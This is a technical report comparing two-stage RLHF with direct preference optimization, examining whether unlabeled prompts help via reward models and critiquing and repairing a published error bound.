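# Reward models and unlabeled prompts: what two-stage RLHF can gain over direct preference optimization

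## Two ways to learn from preferences, and the data each can use

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games and later applied it to text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to build InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows written instructions. RLHF normally comes after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word over a huge body of text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good answers that people wrote. Good answers are slow to write, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there is often no single correct answer. Comparing two answers is usually much easier, so RLHF uses comparisons.

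There are two main ways to train a language model on preference comparisons. Two-stage RLHF first trains a separate reward model to score answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. DPO is much simpler to run, but on its own it can't learn from prompts that nobody has labeled, whereas a reward model can score answers to any prompt. Researchers disagree about how much this matters.

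### From a comparison to a reward

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. A user asks who the South African president is. The model Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change, and suggests checking a recent source. The user prefers GPT-4's answer.

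That is one labeled pair, consisting of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. A preference dataset holds $n$ such pairs. The label shows which response was preferred, but not by how much, or whether the right name or the polite caveat decided it.

To get from such labels to a score, both methods normally assume the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

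$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}+e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When the gap in reward is 0, each response is equally likely to be chosen. The better response is chosen about 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and about 88% when it is 2. Since only gaps matter, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities. DPO depends on this property.

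In its basic form, the model also assumes that all annotators share one reward and that their disagreements are noise. Annotators often disagree. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), a study of annotation budgets, cites a 63% agreement rate between annotators on the helpfulness data Anthropic collected in 2022.

Two-stage RLHF fits a reward model $r_\phi$ by maximum likelihood, which here means choosing the parameters $\phi$ that make the observed labels most probable:

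$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i,y_{w,i})-r_\phi(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

In practice, developers replace a pretrained language model's output layer with one that outputs a single number. If the rest of the network stays fixed, training the new layer is logistic regression. The network turns each prompt and response into a list of features (4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA), and the regression finds the weights on the differences between two responses' features that best predict which response was preferred.

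In the logistic version, any generalization has to come from features that prompts share. A weight learned from the South African question applies to every other prompt whose answers differ along the same feature, so the reward model can output a score for any prompt. But if the regression gave weight to "has a polite caveat" when what mattered was "names the right person", the same error affects its scores on new prompts.

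### The policy step and its exact solution

The second stage trains the language model, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy: $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The model as it stood before preference training is the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The goal is a high average reward without straying too far from the reference:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

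The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only reliable on responses like the ones people compared. Without it, training can push the policy toward odd responses that the reward model overrates.

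This problem has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x).$$

Substituting $\pi_r$ back in confirms this. For any policy $\pi$, the bracket in the objective equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero when $\pi=\pi_r$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi_r$ is the only maximizer.

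Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the reference policy answers the South African question with "Zuma" 60% of the time and "Ramaphosa" 40% of the time, and that the reward gap is 2 in favor of Ramaphosa. With $\beta=1$, the best policy answers "Ramaphosa" about 83% of the time. With $\beta=4$ it does so only 52% of the time, because the larger penalty keeps it closer to the reference policy.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, since the sum runs over every possible text. Two-stage RLHF therefore approaches the optimum by reinforcement learning, typically with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. In each round, the current policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm subtracts $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the score. An update then makes high-scoring responses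 more likely. This loop needs only prompts and a reward model, so it can run without human labels.

### How DPO drops the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues start from the same optimum and run it backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is best for it:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The troublesome $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains of the reward is the implicit reward,

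$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the language model itself. Putting it into the reward-model likelihood gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i})-\hat r_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

This is the same classification problem as before, except that the language model takes the place of the reward model. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. At the start the policy equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair gets a weight of one half. The weight then shrinks for pairs the policy already ranks correctly and grows for pairs it ranks incorrectly. Training never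 samples from the model.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, the implicit reward can represent any reward consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, up to a shift per prompt that makes no difference. So in principle DPO loses no expressive power, and the two methods have the same target. They differ in how they can use a finite dataset.

The cancellation of $Z(x)$ makes DPO simple, but it also confines DPO to its preference dataset. $Z(x)$ drops out only when there are two responses to one prompt and a label for the winner, so a prompt without a label contributes no term to the DPO loss. Li, Xu and Yu (2023) argue in *Policy Optimization in RLHF* that the two stages can be merged into one loss only if the reward and the policy train on the same data.

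### Three kinds of training data

Li and colleagues separate the data that could feed the policy step, and the separation is worth keeping.

| Data for training the policy | Who or what judges the responses | Method that can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled pairs | A person | DPO |
| On-policy responses to labeled prompts | The reward model | Two-stage RLHF |
| On-policy responses to unlabeled prompts | The reward model | Two-stage RLHF |

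Two-stage RLHF also needs labeled pairs, but only to fit the reward model. It then trains the policy on new responses that the policy generates, rather than on those in the labeled pairs.

For the South African question, DPO trains on exactly two answers, both written by other models, so some of the training may go into text the policy would rarely produce. When the pairs come from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses, which narrows the mismatch. Two-stage RLHF can sample a hundred answers to the same question from the policy and score each one, including answers no annotator saw, such as "Ramaphosa" with no caveat. This gain comes from more responses and needs no new prompts.

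Two-stage RLHF can use additional prompts by sampling the policy's answers to questions that have no labeled answers, such as one about the president of Brazil. This gain in prompts helps if the labeled prompts are too few or too narrow to represent the questions users will ask later. The two gains reduce different errors, which Li and colleagues bound with separate terms.

Fresh responses to old prompts and responses to new prompts are easy to confuse, partly because Li and colleagues' paper uses "out-of-preference data" for both. Experiments can also fail to separate their effects. If PPO with extra prompts beats DPO, the cause could be the new prompts, the fresh responses, or the change of algorithm. To isolate the effect of the prompts, an experimenter has to keep the reward model and the training algorithm fixed and change only the set of prompts.

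InstructGPT is the standard example of policy training on unlabeled prompts. Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on 33,000 labeled prompts and ran PPO on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. Labelers ranked several responses to each prompt, so the labeled pairs outnumbered the unlabeled prompts by an even wider margin. Li and colleagues cite this work for the remark that there are usually at least as many unlabeled prompts as labeled pairs ($m\geq n$), but these figures don't support it.

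The table also describes DPO in its original form, with human labels, but the loss works with labels from any source. In *WildReward* (2026), a reward model scores several sampled responses to each of about 20,000 prompts, and the best and worst become a pair for DPO. The responses come from the starting policy in one version and from the policy as it trains in another. So DPO can use unlabeled prompts, but only with a reward model, which it was designed to avoid. It is therefore unclear whether the advantage comes from two-stage RLHF or from reward models in general.

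### What labels cost and what prompts cost

The argument for using unlabeled prompts depends on the price of human labels. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human-labeled example costs between \$1.30 and \$1.55, dividing the crowdworker bill of a 2022 project, at least \$60,000, by its 39,000 to 45,000 examples. This rough figure covers only labor, and expert annotators would surely cost more. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) had earlier estimated \$0.67 per human preference label, based on the list price of a commercial annotation service.

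Prompts, by contrast, accumulate wherever people use chatbots. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released one million real conversations with 25 language models, collected over five months from a free website. The dataset has no human preference labels, and buying one labeled pair per conversation at \$1.30 each would cost \$1.3 million. A newer collection, WildChat-4.8M, has around 4.8 million conversations (*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, 2026).

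Breadth may matter more than size here. Zheng and colleagues list Anthropic's preference dataset at about 339,000 conversations, from 143 users, in one language. Their own dataset has a million conversations, from about 210,000 IP addresses and in more than 150 languages. If labeled prompts are too narrow a sample of what people ask, this is the kind of data that would fix that.

The count of one million somewhat overstates the supply of useful prompts. The conversations average two turns, so they aren't a million standalone questions. Some clusters consist of near-identical prompts that look script-generated, and a moderation filter flagged about 5% of the conversations. Training on the prompts also takes computation, because the policy has to generate responses, the reward model has to score them, and the policy then has to be updated.

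A bigger complication is that labels are expensive only if they have to come from people. Banerjee and colleagues had one open model write conversations and candidate responses and another judge each pair of responses with 32 votes. Generating and judging a pair cost about two cents for summarization and one cent for helpfulness, where human pairs cost roughly 130 times as much. They then trained models with DPO on each kind of data. On helpfulness, the synthetic pairs matched or beat the human ones at every budget from \$100 to \$1,000. Human data overtook them only at \$13,000, and only for two of the three base models. The scores come from an AI judge, which might favor AI-made data, though it agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. Someone content with AI judgments can buy labels for new prompts cheaply and keep using plain DPO, so the price argument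 for two-stage RLHF is strongest where the judgments have to be human.

Two-stage RLHF spends the labeling budget on $n$ preference pairs and fits a reward model to them. It then trains the policy on $m$ prompts, with $m$ as large as the computing budget allows. Li and colleagues stress that the extra prompts require only computation, not further preference data. If the reward model generalizes, meaning that it ranks responses correctly on prompts outside the labeled set, then every unlabeled prompt provides training signal. An obvious reason for doubt is that the extra prompts add no human judgment beyond the first $n$ pairs.

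## Theory: an error bound with a term for the number of prompts

Li and colleagues attribute the gain from unlabeled prompts to better sampling, not better labels. They derive an error bound, an upper limit on how far a trained policy can fall short of the best one, with one term for errors in the reward model and another for having too few prompts. Unlabeled prompts reduce only the second term.

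Their setting is a contextual bandit. A prompt $x$ arrives from a fixed distribution, the policy picks one response $y$, a reward follows, and nothing carries over to the next prompt. The value of a policy is its average true reward,

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r^*(x,y),$$

with rewards between 0 and 1. The quantity to bound is the gap $V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)$ between the best policy $\pi^*$ and the trained policy $\hat\pi$, which can't exceed 1.

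### Three methods and three errors

Li and colleagues name one method for each of the three kinds of training data. Reward-model-free policy optimization (RMF-PO) uses only the labeled pairs. Reward-model-based policy optimization (RMB-PO) solves the KL-penalized problem of two-stage RLHF on the $n$ labeled prompts, and RMB-PO+ solves it on $m$ unlabeled prompts instead.

The printed formula for RMF-PO contains an error. Its reward term adds up the scores of the two labeled responses without weighting them by the policy, so the reference policy maximizes the formula. The proof relies only on the evidently intended method, which estimates each policy's average reward from the labeled responses and picks the policy with the highest estimate.

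Three errors then separate a trained policy from the best one. The reward error is the reward model's worst mistake on any prompt and response:

$$\varepsilon_r=\sup_{x,y}\,|r_\phi(x,y)-r^*(x,y)|.$$

The prompt-sampling error comes from averaging over a finite set of prompts. Writing $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_x$ for that finite average,

$$\varepsilon_s=\sup_{\pi}\,\sup_{r}\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r(x,y)-\hat{\mathbb{E}}_x\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r(x,y)\Big),$$

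where the supremum, roughly the largest possible value, runs over all policies and all rewards between 0 and 1. The response-sampling error $\varepsilon_a$ has the same form, but it concerns the average over responses to a single prompt, which RMF-PO estimates from two examples. RMB-PO also samples a finite number of responses in practice. Li and colleagues leave that error out because more computation reduces it.

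### Proposition 1 and its proof

Proposition 1 covers the case without a KL penalty, $\beta=0$:

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi_{\text{RMB}})\le 2\varepsilon_r+2\varepsilon_s,\qquad V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi_{\text{RMF}})\le 2\varepsilon_r+2\varepsilon_s+2\varepsilon_a.$$

The proof moves from the true reward to the quantity that training maximizes, and back again. Let $V_\phi(\pi)$ be the average learned reward over all prompts, and $\hat V_\phi(\pi)$ the average learned reward over the training prompts alone. The gap for RMB-PO splits into five pieces:

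$$\begin{aligned}V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)=\;&\big[V(\pi^*)-V_\phi(\pi^*)\big]+\big[V_\phi(\pi^*)-\hat V_\phi(\pi^*)\big]\\&+\big[\hat V_\phi(\pi^*)-\hat V_\phi(\hat\pi)\big]\\&+\big[\hat V_\phi(\hat\pi)-V_\phi(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[V_\phi(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\big].\end{aligned}$$

The outermost brackets are the errors from replacing the true reward with the learned one, and each is at most $\varepsilon_r$. The brackets next to them are the errors from replacing all prompts with the training prompts, and each is at most $\varepsilon_s$. The middle bracket can't be positive, because $\hat\pi$ maximizes $\hat V_\phi$. The sum is therefore at most $2\varepsilon_r+2\varepsilon_s$. The factor of 2 appears because each replacement happens once for the best policy and once for the trained one.

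For RMF-PO, the middle bracket can be positive because the method maximizes an estimate from the labeled responses rather than $\hat V_\phi$. Switching from $\hat V_\phi$ to that estimate and back adds $\varepsilon_a$ to the bound each way.

Li and colleagues give no separate proof for RMB-PO+, but they note that the analysis is similar and that $\varepsilon_s$ is generally smaller because there are more prompts. The argument for the five pieces still holds when $\hat V_\phi$ averages over $m$ unlabeled prompts, so the bound becomes $2\varepsilon_r(n)+2\varepsilon_s(m)$, where the first term depends on the labeled pairs and the second on the policy-training prompts.

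### What more prompts do to the bound

Suppose both errors are 0.10 when $m=n$ and $\varepsilon_s$ falls as $1/\sqrt m$, the usual rate for averages over random samples. The figures are made up to show how the bound behaves.

| Policy-training prompts | Reward error | Prompt-sampling error | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $m=n$ | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.40 |
| $m=2n$ | 0.10 | 0.071 | 0.34 |
| $m=10n$ | 0.10 | 0.032 | 0.26 |
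| $m=100n$ | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.22 |
| no limit | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 |

Using ten times as many prompts lowers the bound by 0.14, and any further increase can lower it by only another 0.06. Adding unlabeled prompts cannot lower the bound below 0.20, which is twice the reward error.

More labels would lower both terms. If $\varepsilon_r$ also falls as $1/\sqrt n$, quadrupling the labeled pairs and training only on their prompts reduces both errors to 0.05 and the bound to 0.20, the same bound that unlimited unlabeled prompts give. Starting from 10,000 pairs, this takes 30,000 more, which would cost about \$39,000 at Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of \$1.30 per label.

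The initial split between reward error and prompt-sampling error matters as much as the number of prompts. With a reward error of 0.18 and a prompt-sampling error of 0.02, the bound also begins at 0.40, but unlabeled prompts can lower it only to 0.36. If the two errors are swapped, unlabeled prompts can lower the bound to 0.04. So the argument for unlabeled prompts is strongest when the reward model is already good and there are few labeled prompts.

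Even if we accept the bound, it has two limitations. It assumes that the unlabeled prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts the model will face later. If they don't, the mismatch adds an error that doesn't shrink as $m$ grows. The bound also makes extra prompts look harmless, because $\varepsilon_r$ is a worst case over all responses and doesn't depend on the policy. The proof needs only the reward model's average error on the responses that $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ give. On the trained policy's responses, the harmful error is overrating, and training selects for responses with high scores. More training on more prompts can therefore lead the policy to more overrated responses, raising the actual loss while the bound falls.

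### Why the prompt term is usually empty

The supremum in the definition of $\varepsilon_s$ is over all rewards between 0 and 1, including those that depend only on the prompt. For these rewards, the largest possible difference between the true average and the sample average is the total variation distance between the true and sampled prompt distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of prompts.

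For continuous prompts, that distance is always 1. A reward of 0 on the $m$ training prompts and 1 everywhere else has a sample average of 0 but a true average of 1, because a finite set of points has probability zero. The bound is then at least 2, while the gap can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous for every $m$. Li and colleagues' simulations draw prompts from the interval $[0,1]$ and from a 50-dimensional cube, so Proposition 1 can't explain the gains from extra prompts that they report there.

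There are only finitely many prompts of a given length, but too many for this to help much. If a billion prompts were equally likely and training used a million different ones, $\varepsilon_s$ would be 0.999. With $K$ equally likely prompts, the expected distance is at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{K/m}$, which guarantees 0.10 only once $m$ reaches $25K$, or 25 samples per possible prompt. The $1/\sqrt m$ rate in the table is therefore correct for a small set of recurring questions but badly wrong for open conversation.

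The response-sampling error has the same problem. If a policy always gives some response outside the labeled pair, and the reward is 1 for that response and 0 for the two in the pair, then the estimate is 0 and the true value is 1, so $\varepsilon_a$ is also 1.

I think a tighter proof alone wouldn't fix this. If the policy can be any function, training it on a million prompts doesn't constrain its response to the next one. It can answer every training prompt perfectly and every other prompt terribly, and still maximize the training objective. Li and colleagues call their analysis "quite basic" because it measures all errors in the worst case, and they suggest improving it with finite-sample analysis.

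### Repairing the bound

The repair is to stop allowing any policy at all. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one prompt changes its answers to others. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that training can reach. The proof then needs only

$$\varepsilon_s(\Pi)=\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\Big|\mathbb{E}_x\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r_\phi(x,y)-\hat{\mathbb{E}}_x\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r_\phi(x,y)\Big|,$$

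with the one reward model that exists in place of the supremum over all rewards.

If $\Pi$ contains $N$ policies, a standard argument bounds this quantity. For a single policy, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average over $m$ independent prompts misses the true average by more than $t$ to $2e^{-2mt^2}$. Adding up that chance over all $N$ policies gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

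$$\varepsilon_s(\Pi)\le\sqrt{\frac{\log(2N/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With a million candidate policies and $\delta=0.05$, the right-hand side is about 0.094 for 1,000 prompts and 0.030 for 10,000. The bound has the same $1/\sqrt m$ pattern as the table, and it also covers continuous prompts. For infinite sets of policies, other measures of complexity replace $\log N$, and the error is of order $\sqrt{\text{complexity}/m}$.

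The argument requires prompts that were not used to fit $r_\phi$. RMB-PO reuses the labeled prompts, so its reward model depends on them, and the bound must hold for a set of possible reward models at once. Fresh prompts therefore have a small theoretical advantage even when $m=n$.

If the best policy overall lies outside $\Pi$, the distance between it and the best policy inside $\Pi$ is an extra error that increasing $n$ or $m$ does not reduce. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) reports that in this case RLHF still finds the best policy in the class, while DPO may not.

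The other problem is that nobody can measure a language model's complexity directly. If we count parameters, seven billion at 16 bits each make $\log N$ about $7.8\times10^{10}$, and the formula then requires about four trillion prompts to reach an error of 0.10. The effective complexity must be much smaller, since fine-tuning starts from the reference policy and the penalty keeps the model near it, but without a value for that complexity the repaired bound gives a rate but no usable number.

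### Constants, the penalty and DPO

Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards for the same prompt, as Liu and colleagues stress. This makes $\varepsilon_r$ as defined too strict. A reward model that ranks every answer to the South African question perfectly but adds 5 to all of their scores has a reward error of 5, and more labels won't remove it. The fix is easy. Adding a constant $c(x)$ to every response's reward for a prompt doesn't change which policy is best, so the proof works just as well after subtracting the most favorable constant for each prompt:

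$$\varepsilon_r'=\inf_{c}\,\sup_{x,y}\,|r_\phi(x,y)-r^*(x,y)-c(x)|.$$

This version can go to zero as $n$ grows if the reward model can represent the true reward and the labeled pairs cover the relevant prompts and responses.

Assuming $\beta=0$ removes the penalty that every practical version of two-stage RLHF uses. With the penalty restored, the best penalized policy scores at least as well on the penalized objective as $\pi^*$ does, so its true value is at most $\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ below that of $\pi^*$. If the reference policy gives the best answer 1% of the time and $\pi^*$ always gives it, the divergence is $\log 100\approx4.6$, and the gap is at most 0.046 for $\beta=0.01$ and 0.46 for $\beta=0.1$. More data doesn't reduce this gap unless the developer also lowers $\beta$.

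Setting $\beta=0$ makes no sense for DPO, because its implicit reward is proportional to $\beta$ and the loss would equal $\log 2$ for every policy. This is one sign that RMF-PO is a stylized stand-in for DPO. RMF-PO takes a reward model and then maximizes it on two responses per prompt, whereas DPO fits the policy and the reward together.

A DPO policy is by construction the exact optimum for its own implicit reward on every prompt, seen or unseen. Repeating the proof with the penalized objective therefore gives a gap of at most twice the error of the implicit reward (after subtracting constants), with no term for prompt or response sampling. DPO's error is all in the implicit reward, which may be badly wrong on unseen prompts. So whether RLHF beats DPO depends on whether the explicit reward model's error plus the prompt-sampling error is smaller than the implicit reward's error. Proposition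 1 doesn't compare these errors, and it couldn't settle the ranking anyway, because a larger upper bound for one method doesn't imply a larger gap.

### Finite-sample results

Later theory replaces the abstract errors with rates in the sample sizes, but none of the results below establishes how much two-stage RLHF gains from a larger $m$. They tend to hold one of the two sample sizes fixed or to study a problem in which unlabeled data are used differently.

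Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, derive rates in $n$ alone. They assume a reward that is linear in $d_R$ features and a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in $d_P$ features, up to normalization. Apart from the loss due to the penalty, the gap is of order $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ for RLHF, ignoring logarithms, and $d_P/(\beta n)$ for DPO. With $\beta$ of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, the DPO rate becomes $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. RLHF therefore has a smaller error term when the reward is simpler than the policy. With 100 reward features and 10,000 policy features, it is ten times smaller, up to constants. This advantage does not come from unlabeled data, because RLHF trains its policy only on the labeled prompts in this analysis. The advantage can reverse when no linear reward fits the true one, because RLHF then keeps a constant extra error, while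 DPO can reduce its own by tuning $\beta$.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) make the opposite simplification in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. They take the true reward as given and study how performance depends on the number of prompts (their $n$ is this report's $m$). Their reward is also linear, and their policies are exactly those that are optimal for some linear reward. If the prompts vary enough for the policy's responses to differ along every feature, then above a finite number of prompts, roughly proportional to the number of features, the training problem's only solution is the true one and the prompt-sampling error is zero. Under a weaker condition, in which the training prompts leave out a part of the feature space that shrinks at least as fast as $1/m$, they prove a gap of order $1/\sqrt m$ up to logarithms, independent of the number of features.

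That is a proper version of the repair, with a strong coverage assumption in place of the unknown complexity. It also covers optimization. To match the $1/\sqrt m$ rate, gradient ascent needs about $m^2$ steps, and the stochastic version, which uses one prompt per step, needs about $m^4$. With 1,000 prompts, that is a million steps for the first and a trillion for the second. Real training needs far fewer steps than these worst-case guarantees, but they do qualify the idea that extra prompts require "only" more computation.

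A separate result supports the claim that the labels set a floor on the error. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) proves that a learner who picks prompts uniformly at random for labeling, fits a reward, and then always chooses the highest-scoring response can keep a gap that is bounded away from zero. The proof uses a case with more distinct prompts than labels, where the learner can fail if every labeled prompt happens to be of the same "good" kind. Unlimited unlabeled prompts wouldn't help, because this learner already acts on its learned reward for every prompt.

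The RLHF result in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) has two sample sizes, $m$ and $n$, but both count comparisons that people label. One round of comparisons uses responses from the reference policy, and the other uses responses from an intermediate policy.

Rates in labeled and unlabeled data together do exist in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recorded sequences of states and actions. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider $N_0$ records with rewards and $N_1$ without. Their algorithm fits a reward to the labeled records, lowers it where the fit is uncertain, and uses it to score the rest. The gap is at most

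$$\frac{2c\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{d^3\zeta_1}{N_0C_0+N_1C_1}}+\frac{4\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d^2\zeta_2}{N_0C_0}}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $r_{\max}$ the largest reward, $c$ a constant, and $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ logarithmic factors. The coverage coefficients $C_0$ and $C_1$ measure how well each dataset covers what the best policy would do, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

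This bound has the same form as $2\varepsilon_r(n)+2\varepsilon_s(m)$, with one term that unlabeled data reduce and another that depends only on labels. With equal coverage and nine unlabeled records for each labeled one, the reducible term falls to 32% of its size. But the mechanism is different, because the agent learns from unlabeled records which state follows which action. Hu and colleagues observe that with enough of these records, the problem becomes a linear bandit. RLHF with one response per prompt is already a bandit problem, so it has no use for the knowledge that unlabeled data provide in their theorem.

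The preference-based versions have the same structure. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the number of recorded transitions controls the uncertainty about what follows each action, and the number of preferences controls the uncertainty about rewards. *OPRIDE* (2026) likewise splits the gap into an offline-data error and a preference error, and reports that offline data cut the preference error by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ compared with purely online learning. That factor is 100 for $\gamma=0.99$ and 1 for a one-step problem, where $\gamma=0$. Multi-turn conversations lie in between, because the user's next message depends on the model's answer, and unlabeled chat logs contain information about that dependence.

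The closest match to the one-step setting is *Semi-supervised Batch Learning From Logged Data* (2022), which deals with problems like advertising, where a log records which ad each customer saw but often not whether it worked. Its method uses the records without feedback to estimate a KL penalty between the new policy and the one that produced the log, since that penalty doesn't depend on feedback. The same is true of the KL penalty in RLHF, so developers could compute it on unlabeled prompts without a reward model, and could add it to DPO. That would limit how far the policy drifts on those prompts, but it wouldn't provide information about which answers are better.

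## Theory: when extra prompts change the learned policy and when they do not

Li and colleagues' error bound falls with every added prompt, but whether the trained policy changes depends on which policies training can reach. If one of them is optimal for the learned reward at every prompt, adding prompts may not change the trained policy. If none is, training has to trade off reward between prompts, and the resulting policy depends on which prompts it uses.

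### One policy that is best at every prompt

Take the learned reward $r$ as fixed. At a single prompt, the penalized objective equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$, where $\pi_r$ is the closed-form optimum. Let $q_x$ be the share of prompt $x$ among the policy-training prompts. The full objective is then

$$J_q(\pi)=\beta\sum_x q_x\log Z(x)-\beta\sum_x q_x\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_r(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

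The first sum doesn't depend on the policy, so the policy step minimizes the weighted divergence from $\pi_r$ over the reachable set $\Pi$. If $\Pi$ contains $\pi_r$, choosing it makes every divergence zero, including those for added prompts, whatever the shares are.

Suppose $\beta=1$ and the learned reward favors the current president by 2 on both the South African question ("Ramaphosa") and the Brazilian one. Suppose also that the policy has a single adjustable weight, on the feature "names the current president". Training on the South African question sets the weight to 2. The same weight is optimal for the Brazilian question, so adding that question to the training prompts does not change the learned policy.

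This works only because the South African question determines the weight. A policy that stored separate answer probabilities for every prompt could also represent $\pi_r$, but training it on the South African question would leave its answer about Brazil unchanged from the reference policy. Adding the Brazilian question would then change the policy a great deal. The zero-gain result therefore needs a policy class that can represent $\pi_r$ and is constrained enough for the existing prompts to determine it. The coverage condition of Li, Yi and colleagues, under which the prompt-sampling error drops to zero, guarantees the second requirement. The result also assumes that training reaches the optimum, which PPO on a real language model may not do.

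The same formula explains why DPO can't learn from unlabeled prompts by scoring its own answers. A DPO policy is already optimal for its implicit reward, a fact that *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* uses throughout its comparison of the two methods. Suppose a developer runs PPO on new prompts, starting from the DPO policy and using its implicit reward with the same $\beta$ and reference policy. Every divergence in the formula is zero at the start, so the exact gradient is zero too. Unlabeled prompts can help only if the scores come from a reward model that differs from the policy's implicit reward.

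### Shared features make the two methods identical

In one well-studied setting, DPO and two-stage RLHF return the same parameters. Let $\psi(x,y)$ be a list of features of a prompt and response, and let the reward model and the policy both be linear in them, up to normalization:

$$r_\phi(x,y)=\beta\,\phi^\top\psi(x,y),\qquad \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta^\top\psi(x,y)}.$$

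The gap in implicit reward between the two responses of pair $i$ is $\beta\,\theta^\top\Delta_i$, with $\Delta_i=\psi(x_i,y_{w,i})-\psi(x_i,y_{l,i})$, because the normalizing constant cancels. The DPO loss is therefore

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma(\beta\,\theta^\top\Delta_i),$$

and the reward-model loss is the same function with $\phi$ in place of $\theta$. Both fits give the same weights $\hat\phi=\hat\theta$. The policy step then finds the best policy for $r_{\hat\phi}$, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\hat\phi^\top\psi}$. That is the DPO policy. This holds for any finite set of labeled pairs, and running the policy step on a million unlabeled prompts would return the same weights again.

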